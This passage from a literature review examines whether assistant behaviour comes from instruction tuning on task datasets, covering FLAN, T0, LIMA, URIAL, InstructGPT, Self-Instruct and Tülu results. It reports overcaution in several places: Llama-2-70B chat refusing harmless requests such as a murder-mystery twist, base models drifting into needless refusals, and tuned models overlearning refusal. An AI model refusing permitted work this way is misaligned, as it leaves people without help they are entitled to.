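Yin and colleagues also deleted phrases from definitions as long as performance didn't fall. The 3-billion-parameter T5 improved from 50.3 to 53.1 with 41% of the words left. The deleted phrases sometimes included the instruction's main verb, which a person would need.

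### Rewording and familiar formats

A model that reads should cope with a new wording of a familiar request. Sun, Shaib and Wallace (2023), in *Evaluating the Zero-shot Robustness of Instruction-tuned Language Models*, collected 319 new instructions from graduate students in language processing and compared them with wordings from the models' training data. The new wordings lowered average accuracy by 2.2 points for Flan-T5 with 11 billion parameters, 2.8 for T0++ and 5.6 for Alpaca-7B, a version of LLaMA tuned on generated instructions and answers. (The introduction to the paper gives a drop of 6.9 points for Flan-T5, which doesn't match its table of results.)

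Some losses were much larger than these averages. T0++ fell from 66.1% to 54.7% on yes-or-no tasks, and Alpaca-7B fell from 32.1% to 16.4% on tasks with several categories. Most of the models lost less than a point on MMLU, probably because the students' instructions for multiple-choice questions resembled those used in training.

Sun and colleagues also tested Flan-T5 on seven datasets with an instruction from its training data that was for the wrong task but had the right answer format. On average, the model did better with this instruction than with a correct one that was not in its training data. Of all the rewording results, this one best fits the format explanation.

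*Exploring Format Consistency for Instruction Tuning* (2023) addresses the mismatch between training and test wording by using GPT-3.5 to rewrite test instructions in the style of the training data. For example, "output the opposite of" becomes a full sentence asking for an antonym. Yin and colleagues rewrote definitions in a common structure and gave models some training on it, which raised scores by 4.0 points for the 0.8-billion-parameter T5 and 2.0 points for the 3-billion-parameter one.

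However, instruction tuning does not necessarily cause sensitivity to wording. *Does Instruction Tuning Make LLMs More Consistent?* (Fierro, Li and Søgaard, 2024) compared tuned models with their untuned counterparts and found that the tuned ones generally responded more consistently to small changes in the input, so instruction tuning may reduce this sensitivity without removing it.

### Conflict tests since 2025

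Recent tests often use instructions that conflict with a model's usual behaviour. *Task Competence Is Not Instruction Following* (2026) keeps each question fixed and tells small models to answer it either correctly or incorrectly. A model can reliably avoid the correct answer only if it can identify it, so this design separates task competence from instruction following better than Webson and Pavlick's first experiment did. The paper recommends reporting the two separately.

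*Inverse IFEval* (2025) covers eight kinds of request that go against training conventions, including this one, requests for code without comments and requests for text with deliberate flaws. It points out that post-training data seldom includes requests for wrong answers. *Absurd World* (2026) similarly finds failures when explicit rules contradict what a model has learned about a subject. *The Atomic Instruction Gap* (2025) reports that even a harmless change to the style of the option labels significantly lowered scores on MMLU and a harder version of it.

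These failures are usually partial. *Beyond Surface Alignment* (2026) tested whether a model identified only as ChatGPT could apply negated rules or rules with reversed truth values. The model got 70% to 80% of the resulting states right, where guessing would give 50% and ignoring the new rule would give 0%. It did much worse at reproducing the individual steps, mostly scoring 10% to 20%. The model must have used the rule to some extent, although ordinary associations still interfered.

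### Do small models and classification tasks understate understanding?

Defenders of the reading explanation can reply that most of these experiments used models with 11 billion parameters or fewer and tasks with only a few possible answers. Small models may be too weak to use an instruction's meaning, and knowing the format is especially useful when there are few possible answers.

There is good evidence that the content of instructions affects larger models more. In the study by Yin and colleagues, including a full definition instead of none raised the smallest model's score by 1.5 points and the largest model's by 9.4. For T0, the gap in scores between correct and extremely misleading instructions grew from 1 point at 3 billion parameters to 14 points at 11 billion, with the same training data.

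The drop in performance from new wordings, however, didn't shrink as Flan-T5 grew from 80 million to 11 billion parameters. *Can Large Language Models Truly Understand Prompts?* (2022) reports that scaling did little to help models obey negated instructions, but fine-tuning on such instructions did help. A larger model may use the meaning of an instruction and still do best with familiar wording.

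Kung and Peng's results also give some support to the point about classification. When they removed the definitions at test time, Alpaca's score fell by 9.6 points on written tasks but only 3.4 on classification, where it still had the labels. Some of the loss may have come from the unfamiliar prompt. An open-ended request has no list of labels, and a model can't work out what the user needs advice about from the usual form of advice. Yin and colleagues accept that their analysis applies mainly to conventional language-processing tasks.

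The reply supports the claim that instruction-tuned models have these abilities better than the claim that the abilities come from task datasets. Kung and Peng note that a base model may already understand instructions to some degree, which their experiments could not measure. If so, a model could understand instructions well after tuning even if the tuning had mainly taught it how to answer. Training on responses alone, without the instructions, tests that possibility more directly.

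## Experiments that produce assistant behaviour without task collections

Several groups have tested whether a language model needs training on task datasets to become a good assistant. In place of that training, they gave a base model a long prompt, a thousand carefully chosen examples, answers without the requests they belong to, or a few hand-written rules.

### An assistant made from a prompt

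A few months after the FLAN and T0 papers, Anthropic's *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment* (Askell, Bai and colleagues, December 2021) described an assistant made from a prompt. The researchers used decoder models with up to 52 billion parameters, pre-trained mostly on filtered web pages and books. They put 14 invented conversations before each user's message, all showing an assistant that is always polite, helpful and accurate. Two of the researchers wrote these conversations, which totalled 4,600 words, without optimising them for any test. The base model continued the pattern by writing the assistant's next reply, and the software stopped it when it began a new turn for the user.

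Contractors talked to pairs of these prompted models and chose the more helpful and honest reply, making about 6,000 comparisons. Ratings rose steadily with model size from 197 million to 13 billion parameters but hardly changed from 13 to 52 billion. The team suspected that the contractors could not tell the two largest models apart. A prompt with only one conversation seemed to work less well than the full prompt.

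The prompt also affected behaviour that it didn't demonstrate. The assistant doesn't refuse a harmful request in any of the 14 conversations, yet models given the prompt often avoided harmful behaviour. The larger models also did better on test items about harm with the prompt than without it. The models seem to have inferred from the examples what kind of speaker the assistant is.

Askell and colleagues then trained the effect of the prompt into the model's weights, a method they call context distillation. With $C$ as the prompt, $p_0$ as the original model and $X$ as ordinary text, such as pre-training data, they minimised

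$$L(\theta) = D_{KL}\big(p_0(X \mid C)\,\|\,p_\theta(X)\big)$$

which is a measure of how far the new model without the prompt differs from the old model with it. Contractors preferred the prompted version only about 53% of the time, so the new model retained most of the benefit.

The study shows that a base model could act as an assistant in 2021 without training on task datasets. It doesn't show how good the model was as an assistant, because the contractors compared prompted and distilled models only with one another. The team left out unprompted models, which would have been unlikely to keep to the dialogue format or stop in the right place.

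### LIMA and the superficial alignment hypothesis

In *LIMA*, Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned Meta's 65-billion-parameter LLaMA on just 1,000 examples, without preference training.

| Source of the examples | Number | Mean response, tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Stack Exchange, science and technology | 200 | 523 |
| Stack Exchange, other subjects | 200 | 530 |
| wikiHow articles | 200 | 1,811 |
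| Stories and poems from a Reddit writing forum | 150 | 274 |
| Written by the team | 200 | 334 |
| Super-NaturalInstructions | 50 | 92 |

The last row shows that LIMA includes some task data, but the team chose only tasks with written answers and edited some of them to match the style of the rest. By the averages in the table, these 50 responses make up less than 1% of the target text.

Crowdworkers compared LIMA's responses with those of other models on 300 prompts. They judged LIMA's response equal or better in 43% of cases against GPT-4, 46% against Anthropic's Claude, 58% against Google's Bard and 65% against DaVinci003, an OpenAI model trained on human feedback. They therefore preferred GPT-4's response in 57% of cases. The team also checked 50 of LIMA's responses themselves and found that 44 met the requirements of the prompt. Of 20 responses to requests unlike anything in the training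 data, 16 met the requirements.

LIMA was trained without any conversations, and it failed on 15 of 42 turns in ten live conversations. After the team added 30 example dialogues to the training data, a new version failed on 1 of 46 turns. Thirty dialogues seem too few to have taught the model to converse from scratch.

Zhou and colleagues proposed the superficial alignment hypothesis, which holds that nearly everything a model knows and can do comes from pre-training. Under this hypothesis, alignment (the training that turns a base model into an assistant) teaches the model which of the text formats it can already produce to use with users. They add the corollary that a rather small set of examples should be enough to tune a model. If the hypothesis is right, later assistants could not have gotten their abilities from FLAN and T0. The task datasets taught at most a format, and mostly one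 suited to benchmark questions.

The paper's evidence is narrower than its hypothesis. The team wrote 230 of the 300 test prompts themselves, and they acknowledge that the writers of the test prompts had been in contact with the writers of the training prompts. They also found that training a 7-billion-parameter model on 16 times as much Stack Exchange data did not improve it, but they measured this by ChatGPT's helpfulness ratings, which could miss gains in mathematics or reasoning.

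### Which words tuning changes

Lin, Ravichander and colleagues (2023), in *The Unlocking Spell on Base LLMs*, looked for more direct evidence by comparing tuned models with their base models one token at a time. They first had the tuned model answer a request $q$, always taking its most probable token. At each position $t$, they gave the base model the request and the answer so far, and recorded where the tuned model's next token $o_t$ came in the base model's ranking:

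$$\eta_t = \text{rank of } o_t \text{ under } p_{\text{base}}(\,\cdot \mid q, o_{<t})$$

For Llama-2-7B and its chat version, $\eta_t$ was 1 at 77.7% of positions and no more than 3 at 92.2%. The tokens that moved furthest were mostly stylistic or cautionary words, such as "Thank", "However" and "sorry". The differences were largest near the start of an answer.

This is good evidence that the base model already had most of the factual content. But the percentages make the change look smaller than it is, because at every position the base model is continuing an answer that the tuned model began. The first few tokens can determine whether the text becomes an answer at all. *Instruction Following without Instruction Tuning* (Hewitt, Liu and colleagues, 2024) makes a comparison with chess, where a weak program may choose the same move as a strong one 95% of the time, but it may still be very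 hard to work out which of the other moves to change, and how.

Lin and colleagues also built URIAL, a 1,011-token prompt that contains a description of a helpful assistant and three examples. The example answers engage with the question, list points in detail and close with a summary. GPT-4 rated the helpfulness of the models' answers to 800 ordinary requests from 1 to 5.

| Model | Method | Helpfulness | Mean words |
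|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | Simple template, no examples | 3.05 | 162 |
| Llama-2-7B | Examples with plain answers | 3.32 | 87 |
| Llama-2-7B | URIAL | 4.22 | 200 |
| Llama-2-7B | Meta's chat tuning | 4.10 | 247 |
| Llama-2-7B | Vicuna, tuned on conversations | 4.43 | 185 |
| Mistral-7B | URIAL | 4.57 | 186 |
| Mistral-7B | Mistral's instruction tuning | 4.36 | 155 |
| Llama-2-70B | URIAL | 4.72 | 171 |
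| Llama-2-70B | Meta's chat tuning | 4.50 | 258 |

Lin and colleagues compared URIAL with examples whose answers are in a plain, basic style, such as a bare list of energy sources in reply to a question about renewable energy. They name the Flan collection as a source of such answers, which makes the comparison especially relevant to task datasets. Examples in this style helped the base model only a little, and its answers became much shorter.

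URIAL's lead over some tuned models should be interpreted more cautiously. Meta's 70-billion-parameter chat model refused harmless requests, including one for a twist in a murder mystery, which would lower its score without reflecting a lack of ability. *Is In-Context Learning Sufficient for Instruction Following in LLMs?* (2024) reports a wider test of URIAL on MT-Bench, which uses two-turn conversations. With URIAL, base models did reasonably well on the first turn, but most scored below their official tuned versions. The base models did much worse on the second turn, perhaps because URIAL's prompt includes no examples of follow-up questions.

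URIAL also draws on existing assistants. Lin and colleagues modelled its example answers partly on those of ChatGPT, which often contain lists, a tendency they attribute to preference training. A base model can evidently copy this style from three examples, but people's preference for it had to be discovered first.

### Responses alone, a single task, and three rules

Hewitt and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-2-7B and OLMo-7B on LIMA's responses with the instructions left blank, so the training data didn't show which response belonged to which request. They then compared each model's answers to ordinary requests from AlpacaEval with those of the same base model tuned on LIMA's full instruction-response pairs. A language model judged the answers in pairs, and the scoring corrected for length. A win rate of 50% would mean equal quality.

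They also tuned the models on 374 to 1,000 examples of a single narrow task.

| Training data | Llama-2-7B, % wins | OLMo-7B, % wins |
|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | 2.4 | 4.7 |
| LIMA responses only | 43.3 | 43.7 |
| School mathematics problems | 23.7 | 30.3 |
| Poems from their titles | 22.9 | 21.9 |
| Recipes from their names | 14.6 | 21.5 |
| Short Python programs | 16.9 | 10.4 |
| Chess games from player ratings | 2.1 | 6.3 |

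Training on responses alone worked nearly as well as training on pairs of requests and responses. Some of LIMA's responses restate the request, which might have revealed the connection between the two, but removing most of these restatements made almost no difference for OLMo. Replacing the words "user" and "assistant" in the prompt format with neutral letters lowered Llama's win rate only to 41.8%.

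Hewitt and colleagues offer the explanation that base models can already match responses to instructions. They tested whether a model, given an instruction, assigned a higher probability to the right response than to the response for another instruction. Base Llama-2-7B did so 80.4% of the time, and the instruction-tuned version did so 77.4% of the time. A base model can pass this test and still not answer, because some other continuation, such as a second question, may be more probable than either response. Training on responses makes all good answers more probable, and the probability differences already present in the base model then favour the one that fits the instruction.

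The single-task results are more surprising. A model trained only on mathematics problems could explain how US states got their names, although it often ended such answers with the marker that precedes the final number in its training data. The single-task models won well under 50% of comparisons, even against a modest assistant. But Hewitt and colleagues treat win rates above about 10% as a sign of reasonable responses, and the models for every task except chess reached that level.

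To see how simple the change could be, they left Llama's weights alone and multiplied its probabilities by those of a hand-written model:

$$p_a(w \mid x) = \frac{p_{\text{base}}(w \mid x)\; p_{\text{rules}}(w \mid x)}{Z(x)}$$

Here $w$ is a possible next token, $x$ is the text so far, and $Z$ makes the probabilities add up to 1. The hand-written model's three rules gradually raise the score of the end-of-sequence token as the answer gets longer, penalise tokens the answer has already used, and change the scores of 15 particular tokens by fixed amounts. For example, the third rule lowers the scores of "I" and "should", which tended to lead the base model into needless refusals.

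With these rules, the win rate rose from 2.4% to 24.4%. It fell to 10.4% without the rule about ending, 14.3% without the penalty on repetition and 16.3% without the fixed changes. Much of the base model's failure therefore came from repeating itself and not stopping. Hewitt and colleagues always chose the most probable token, which probably made this worse, since *Is In-Context Learning Sufficient* reports that base models can follow instructions with suitable decoding settings and no examples. But the rules did not make a good assistant. Hewitt and colleagues consider only one of three answers shown in their paper really good.

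If training on a few hundred poems can make a model answer factual questions, then FLAN need not have learned to follow new instructions from the range of tasks in its 62 datasets or the wording of its templates. FLAN's own ablation also suggests this, since a model trained with task labels could later follow instructions written as full sentences.

The narrow datasets that succeeded all have longer answers, whereas many task datasets have one-word labels. Hewitt and colleagues suspect that chess failed partly because games nearly always open with one of a few moves. Labels are just as predictable, so training on them could be more like training on chess than on poems, but the experiments did not include a classification dataset.

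### Evidence that tuning does more than set a style

The strongest evidence against the superficial alignment hypothesis comes from tasks with checkable answers. In *Revisiting the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis*, Raghavendra, Nath and Hendryx (2024) fine-tuned Llama and Mistral models on growing amounts of data for mathematics, programming, instruction following and multi-step questions. Performance $P$ rose with the number of examples $D$ roughly as a power law, $P \propto D^{1/b}$, where $b$ is a constant for each model and task. It kept rising beyond the small number of examples after which the hypothesis's corollary predicts it would level off.

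They also compared tuning Llama-3-8B on 1,000 LIMA examples with tuning it on 1,000 examples of the task itself. The LIMA version solved 14.7% of school mathematics problems and the task-tuned version 46.5%. On multi-step questions, the scores were 21% and 36%. Yet GPT-4o preferred the LIMA version's mathematics answers 84.4% of the time. Ratings from a judge that favours a chatbot's style over correct answers can make it look as if tuning teaches only style, which is a reason to discount the ratings in the LIMA and URIAL studies where correctness matters.

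Raghavendra and colleagues had GPT-4o classify the models' mistakes to separate style from reasoning. Formatting had mostly stopped improving after 100 examples, while reasoning errors kept falling with more data. This supports the hypothesis for style and counts against it for reasoning, but it doesn't show whether the extra examples taught new reasoning or made existing reasoning more reliable.

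They also found that Llama-3-8B answered 8% of direct questions about events after its training cutoff, and 32% after tuning on multi-step questions that contained no information from after the cutoff. The tuning can't have supplied those facts, so the model must have become better at recalling information it already had or at guessing.

*Extracting and Understanding the Superficial Knowledge in Alignment* (2025) finds a similar division by a different method. The study gave a base model only the superficial part of the changes made by tuning. That was enough for safety and avoiding toxic language, but a gap remained in mathematics and on TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions. *What makes Reasoning Models Different?* (2025) likewise suggests that the abilities of models trained to reason at length may be less superficial than the earlier token comparisons implied.

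Much of the disagreement depends on what counts as already having a capability. Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues (2026), in *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity*, propose measuring how much information one must add to a model. For a task $T$, a target score $\delta$ and a model with weights $\theta$, they define

$$C(T_\delta \mid \theta) = \min_P \{\text{len}(P) : \text{score}_T(P_\theta) \ge \delta\}$$

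This is the length of the shortest program $P$ that reaches the target when it can use the model. The program may contain a prompt, compressed training examples or weight changes, all of which count towards its length. The hypothesis is then that many tasks that would otherwise need a long program need only a short one once a pre-trained model is available.

No method can calculate the minimum program size in general, so the team reports upper limits. Programs as small as 151 kilobytes gave strong results on some tasks. Pre-trained models typically needed megabytes to gigabytes to reach their best performance, and post-training reduced this enormously. A short program could plausibly specify a style, but the larger figures suggest that post-training also makes abilities much easier to use, even when pre-training had already made them possible.

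### Base models that have already trained on instructions

All these experiments use the base model as a control and assume it has not learned to be an assistant. That was a fair assumption for Anthropic's 2021 models, which predate ChatGPT, although the web pages they were trained on would have included questions with answers. The assumption is less safe for later models, because web crawls can collect chatbot answers that people post online, and developers also deliberately add instruction data to pretraining data.

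Hewitt and colleagues chose their models with this problem in mind. They had no guarantee that Llama-2's developers had left out instruction data, but OLMo's developers had not intentionally included any. The two models behaved similarly, so deliberate instruction training is unlikely to explain the results, though accidental exposure remains possible.

Newer models are harder to use in these experiments. OLMo 2 and Olmo 3 both trained on FLAN before their developers released them as base models. If such a model acts as an assistant after a short prompt, that is weak evidence of what it could do without task datasets. The same is true if the behaviour appears after a short program is added to Olmo 3, one of the models that Vergara-Browne and colleagues tested.

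*Micro Language Models Enable Instant Responses* (2026) pre-trains very small models on 1.5 billion tokens of instruction dialogues. Because even the first stage of training consists of assistant conversations, the contribution of pre-training can't be separated from that of instruction data in these models.

A better control would vary the instruction data and keep everything else the same. *Midtraining Bridges Pretraining and Posttraining Distributions* (2025) uses this kind of design. It pre-trains models of 70 million to 1 billion parameters on web text, then compares further training on mixtures that include FLAN data with the same amount of further training on web text alone. The models are small, but we know what data was deliberately added to their training.

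### Where the assistant character comes from

Task datasets contain many answers but little description of the character giving them. In *The Persona Selection Model*, Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026) argue that a model learns to simulate many kinds of people and characters from its pre-training text, and that later training selects and refines one of them, the Assistant. They cite Askell and colleagues' prompt as an early example of producing helpful behaviour by setting up such a character. They also point out that assistants sometimes write about "our ancestors" or claim to be wearing a blazer, which would make sense if the Assistant draws on human characters. They are unsure how much of an assistant's behaviour this account explains.

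*The Assistant Axis* (2026) tests this more directly. It identifies a direction in the internal activity of tuned Gemma 2 and Llama 3.1 models that corresponds to the assistant character, then pushes the matching base models in that direction while they complete descriptions of themselves. The completions tended to describe helpful types of people. The study concludes that the assistant character comes mainly from these types, and that later training adds associations such as being an AI. Both base models date from 2024, so their pre-training text may have included chatbot transcripts, but if transcripts were the main source, the completions would probably describe a chatbot more often than a helpful person.

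The assistant's character need not come from a single source. *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (2026) describes the view that later training assembles it from fragments of many speakers, with whatever values those fragments carry. *Story Imprinting* (2026) presents evidence that fine-tuning can also add traits. Assistants trained on stories about human characters picked up some of the characters' arbitrary quirks, such as mentioning bees or crows after an unrelated trigger. Pre-training is unlikely to have supplied these quirks as part of a coherent character, so fine-tuning probably does more than select from existing characters.

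### What is left of the origin claim

Assistants did not need training on task collections. A prompt was enough to produce an assistant in 2021, and LIMA did well with almost no task data. An assistant may still need training on mathematics or multi-step questions to do well on them, but that training need not consist of existing datasets rewritten with templates.

The historical claim is better supported. Zhou and colleagues cite FLAN and T0 among the main work on instruction tuning, and they use the same supervised training with different examples. Hewitt and colleagues describe a shift after ChatGPT's release from datasets based on language-processing tasks to datasets based on what users might want. Developers seem to have kept the procedure and replaced much of the data. But Anthropic also produced an assistant by prompting, so FLAN and T0 were not the only route to assistant behaviour.

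Experiments that leave out task collections can't show whether those collections are enough to produce assistant behaviour. Training on poems or mathematics problems brings out some of this behaviour, so training on hundreds of tasks might too, especially where the answers are more than labels. Testing this requires giving open-ended requests to models trained on task collections, as OpenAI did when it compared InstructGPT with models trained on FLAN and T0 data.

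## Comparisons of models on open-ended requests

Several teams have tuned models on task collections and then tested them on the kinds of request people make to a chatbot.

### GPT-3 tuned on task datasets or on demonstrations

Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, made InstructGPT from GPT-3 in three steps. First, they fine-tuned GPT-3 on about 13,000 good responses that contractors had written to prompts. Second, they trained a reward model to predict how contractors ranked alternative responses to 33,000 prompts. Third, they used reinforcement learning to train the fine-tuned model to produce responses that the reward model scored highly.

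The team fine-tuned the same 175-billion-parameter GPT-3 on FLAN's data and on the data behind T0++. They cut the T0 data from 96 million examples to roughly match FLAN's 1.2 million. They used the reward model to choose the best checkpoint for each dataset, and in both cases that checkpoint came after 896,000 examples.

The test prompts came from customers who had used earlier versions of InstructGPT on OpenAI's website but had not contributed to the training data. Contractors rated the answers from 1 to 7 and compared them with those of the demonstration-tuned model.

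On these requests, both versions tuned on task datasets scored higher than plain GPT-3. Tuning on nearly 900,000 task examples improved scores about as much as giving GPT-3 a well-chosen prompt. To find that prompt, two members of the team each spent an hour experimenting with GPT-3, and they kept the one that the reward model scored highest.

In direct comparisons, contractors preferred InstructGPT's answers to the FLAN version's 78% of the time and to the T0 version's 79% of the time. But InstructGPT had also had preference training, so these figures don't isolate the effect of the task data. The comparison with the demonstration-tuned model is more informative because that model was trained from the same base model by ordinary supervised fine-tuning. The FLAN version won 29.8% of those comparisons and the T0 version 26.8%. Ouyang and colleagues call both versions slightly worse than the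 demonstration-tuned model, which seems an understatement, since both lost about 70% of the time.

Ouyang and colleagues give two reasons for InstructGPT's advantage. First, researchers design public datasets around tasks that software can mark easily, such as classification and question answering. These made up only about 18% of customers' prompts, while open-ended generation and brainstorming made up about 57%. Second, public datasets rarely contain a wide variety of the inputs that real users care about. Both reasons are plausible, but the team didn't test them separately. They also note that a model would need both kinds of data to follow the broadest range of instructions.

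Several features of the test favoured InstructGPT. People had written the prompts for earlier InstructGPT models, so they had probably learned to ask for things those models did well. InstructGPT had trained on prompts from the same source, and some of the contractors who judged the answers had also produced its training data. The demonstration-tuned model had most of the same advantages. A separate group of contractors who had produced no training data preferred InstructGPT to GPT-3 about as often as the original group did, so the raters' familiarity with the training data is less of a concern.

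The team also helped the FLAN and T0 versions by using a model of the contractors' preferences to select their checkpoints. The FLAN version's reward score had levelled off after 400,000 examples, so longer training would probably not have closed the gap. Raters were also told to count long or rambling answers as less helpful, so InstructGPT is unlikely to have won just by writing more.

The results were different on public benchmarks such as DROP, a test of reading comprehension with arithmetic, where GPT-3 scored 27.5 zero-shot and InstructGPT scored 15.2. Training on customers' requests had made the model less suited to this kind of task, just as training on task datasets had left GPT-3 poorly suited to customers' requests. Task datasets did play a small part in InstructGPT's training, since the team built the reward model from a model fine-tuned on nine of them, including BoolQ and DROP.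 They call this mostly a historical accident and say that other starting points gave similar results.

### Flan-PaLM and its base model

Chung and colleagues reached a more favourable conclusion about task collections. Human raters mostly preferred Flan-PaLM's answers to open-ended prompts over those of untuned PaLM.

This is consistent with OpenAI's result because the two teams used different models for comparison. OpenAI's contractors also preferred GPT-3 tuned on FLAN to plain GPT-3. Almost any training on requests and responses should make a better assistant than an untuned base model. Flan-PaLM's training data also contained some dialogue and written reasoning, which the original FLAN collection lacked. A comparison with PaLM tuned on human demonstrations would be a better test of the value of task datasets. In *How Far Can Camels Go?*, Wang and colleagues describe the Flan-PaLM work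 as focused on benchmarks of knowledge and reasoning, with little attention to open-ended requests.

### Training GPT-3 on its own examples

OpenAI's demonstrations differed from the task datasets in subject matter and quality. Wang, Kordi and colleagues (2022), in *Self-Instruct*, compared task datasets with a cheap alternative that was full of mistakes. They started from 175 tasks that they and their labmates had written. They gave untuned GPT-3 eight instructions at a time and had it write new ones, then had it supply inputs and answers. After removing near-duplicates and obvious failures, they had 52,445 instructions and 82,439 examples. One team member checked a sample of 200 examples and found only 54% free of errors.

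The team fine-tuned one copy of GPT-3 on this data, another on 50,000 examples from T0's collection, and a third on 50,000 examples from Super-NaturalInstructions. They wrote 252 new requests on subjects such as email, social media, entertainment and programming, and graded the models' answers on a four-point scale. The copy trained on self-generated data did much better than the other two. It was only five percentage points behind an early InstructGPT model trained on human demonstrations when answers with minor flaws were counted as acceptable.

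The copy tuned on Super-NaturalInstructions, which was clearly worse at answering the requests written to resemble users' needs, did best on that collection's test tasks. It scored 49.5, compared with 39.9 for the copy tuned on self-generated data and 37.9 for the one tuned on T0's data.

Nearly half of the self-generated examples were flawed and the task datasets had human-made answers, so answer quality can't explain this result. Average length can't explain it either, because the self-generated answers averaged 18.9 words, fewer than the average in Super-NaturalInstructions. The variety and subject matter of the requests are more likely explanations, which supports the reasons that Ouyang and colleagues gave. However, the method's developers also wrote the test requests and graded the answers, and some had helped write the 175 starting tasks. An independent set of requests might have shown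 a smaller difference.

The team also tested the effect of better answers by keeping all the self-generated instructions and inputs but having a later InstructGPT model write new answers. The model trained on them did 10% better on the 252 requests.

### Twelve datasets on the same base model

In *How Far Can Camels Go?*, Wang and colleagues extended this kind of comparison to twelve datasets. They tuned a separate copy of LLaMA-13B on each, with the same chat format and two passes through the data. They also tuned a series of models, called Tülu, on a mixture of seven datasets.

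The table is ordered by the mean length of the training targets. The mathematics and hard-task scores come from prompts that call for written reasoning. The last column shows how often GPT-4 preferred a model's answers to those of Davinci-003, an older OpenAI model.

| Training data | Who or what wrote the answers | Mean target length, tokens | MMLU, % | School mathematics, % | Hard tasks, % | Wins, % |
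|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | 42.3 | 14.5 | 39.3 | – |
| Unnatural Instructions | Davinci-002 | 23.6 | 46.4 | 8.0 | 33.7 | 8.4 |
| Self-Instruct | GPT-3 | 29.3 | 30.4 | 11.0 | 30.7 | 5.0 |
| Flan V2 | Existing datasets | 31.2 | 50.6 | 20.0 | 40.8 | 3.2 |
| Super-NaturalInstructions | Existing datasets | 38.7 | 49.7 | 4.0 | 4.5 | 4.2 |
| Baize | ChatGPT | 52.8 | 43.7 | 10.0 | 38.7 | 21.9 |
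| CoT | Existing datasets, with reasoning | 53.2 | 44.2 | 40.0 | 41.9 | 6.0 |
| Alpaca | Davinci-003 | 64.6 | 45.0 | 9.5 | 36.6 | 21.9 |
| Code-Alpaca | Davinci-003 | 67.8 | 42.5 | 13.5 | 35.6 | 15.8 |
| Dolly | Databricks employees | 91.3 | 45.6 | 18.0 | 28.4 | 13.7 |
| GPT4-Alpaca | GPT-4 | 161.8 | 46.9 | 16.5 | 38.8 | 63.1 |
| Open Assistant | Crowdsourced writers | 212.5 | 43.3 | 15.0 | 39.6 | 58.1 |
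| ShareGPT | Various chatbots | 357.8 | 49.3 | 27.0 | 40.4 | 70.5 |

(The original table doesn't give a unit for length, but the text refers to the number of tokens in ShareGPT's responses. Tokens also fit the figure of 29.3 for Self-Instruct, whose answers average 18.9 words.)

The model trained on Flan V2, a sample of 100,000 examples from the Flan 2022 collection, had the best MMLU score and the lowest win rate. All three models trained on datasets made from existing task data had win rates of 6% or less.

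Longer targets were associated with higher win rates, with a correlation of about 0.91 calculated from the table. Wang and colleagues found a stronger correlation, 0.96, between win rate and the average number of distinct tokens in a model's own answers. They also replaced GPT-4 as the judge with a rule that always chose the answer with more distinct tokens. The rule gave higher win rates than GPT-4 did, but its results accounted for 91% of the variation in GPT-4's.

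A fuller answer to a request for advice is often more helpful, so even a good judge's choices would correlate with the variety of words. The correlation therefore doesn't mean that GPT-4 judged answers only by their number of tokens, but it makes it hard to tell from these win rates how much worse the Flan V2 model's answers were in any respect other than length.

The study's human evaluation is only indirect evidence, because none of the models in it had trained on task datasets alone. One of them, with 65 billion parameters, was tuned only on human-written data, four-fifths of which came from Flan V2 and the CoT dataset. GPT-4 gave this model a win rate of 43.4%, compared with 48.6% for the 7-billion-parameter version of Tülu, but human raters judged the larger model's answers acceptable more often. GPT-4's comparisons may therefore exaggerate the weakness of models trained on task data,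 at least for users who mainly want an adequate answer.

### Reasoning and toxic text

Tuning on Super-NaturalInstructions lowered LLaMA-13B's score from 14.5% to 4.0% on school mathematics and from 39.3% to 4.5% on the hard tasks. Wang and colleagues suspect that the model partly lost the ability to write out its reasoning because the training data contained few or no examples of this.

Their results for the 7-billion-parameter model fit this explanation well. After the same tuning, its score on the hard tasks rose from 32.2% to 37.4% with prompts that asked for only the answer, but fell from 33.0% to 3.3% with prompts that called for reasoning. The model could still do the tasks, but had lost the ability to do them when prompted to reason. But at 13 billion parameters both scores fell sharply, so the explanation may be incomplete.

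Flan V2 caused no such loss at 13 billion parameters, even though its targets were shorter on average. It includes a small amount of chain-of-thought data, and OPT-IML had already shown that reasoning data could have a large effect when it made up 1% of a mixture. A model trained on targets that are short on average can therefore still write out its reasoning, provided some of those targets do so.

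Wang and colleagues also gave the models prompts designed to elicit hateful text about 14 groups of people and had a classifier label the output. The untuned 13-billion-parameter model produced toxic text 82.6% of the time. Tuning on Super-NaturalInstructions reduced this to 77.3%, and tuning on Flan V2 reduced it to 61.4%. The rate was 5.2% after tuning on Open Assistant, 2.5% after ShareGPT and 1.2% after GPT4-Alpaca.

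Low toxicity in these models probably came largely from refusals. Larger models trained on GPT-written data refused almost every prompt in the toxicity test and produced less toxic text than ChatGPT (27.7%) or GPT-4 (10.6%). Wang and colleagues think these models overlearned refusal. Commercial assistants decline some requests, but a dataset of translations and multiple-choice answers is unlikely to teach a model to do so. Assistant data didn't always teach refusal either. The model tuned on Self-Instruct produced toxic text 89.3% of the time, slightly more than the base model, and the one tuned on Dolly did so 78.9% of the time.

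### Source, subject, quality and length

Flan V2 consists of benchmark tasks from existing datasets, with short answers in single exchanges, while ShareGPT consists of real users' requests with long answers from strong chatbots, often over several turns. Any of these differences, or several together, could explain the 67-point gap in win rate between models trained on the two datasets. Comparing pairs of datasets that share a feature helps narrow down the cause.

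| Pair | Roughly the same | Mean target length, tokens | Wins, % |
|---|---|---|---|
| CoT and Baize | Length | 53.2 and 52.8 | 6.0 and 21.9 |
| Flan V2 and Unnatural Instructions | Both short | 31.2 and 23.6 | 3.2 and 8.4 |
| Dolly and Alpaca | General requests | 91.3 and 64.6 | 13.7 and 21.9 |
| Alpaca and GPT4-Alpaca | Requests identical | 64.6 and 161.8 | 21.9 and 63.1 |

In the first pair, the answers are almost the same length, but the model trained on Baize, a set of ChatGPT's conversations with itself, won more than three times as often as the one trained on task datasets with written reasoning. The content or style of the data must have made some difference. But Baize also has several turns per conversation and more than twice as many examples, so subject matter isn't the only possible cause.

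In the second and third pairs, the dataset with shorter answers produced the higher win rate, which also counts against an explanation based only on length. Still, no dataset with answers under 50 tokens produced a win rate above 10%, and every dataset with answers over 150 tokens produced one above 50%.

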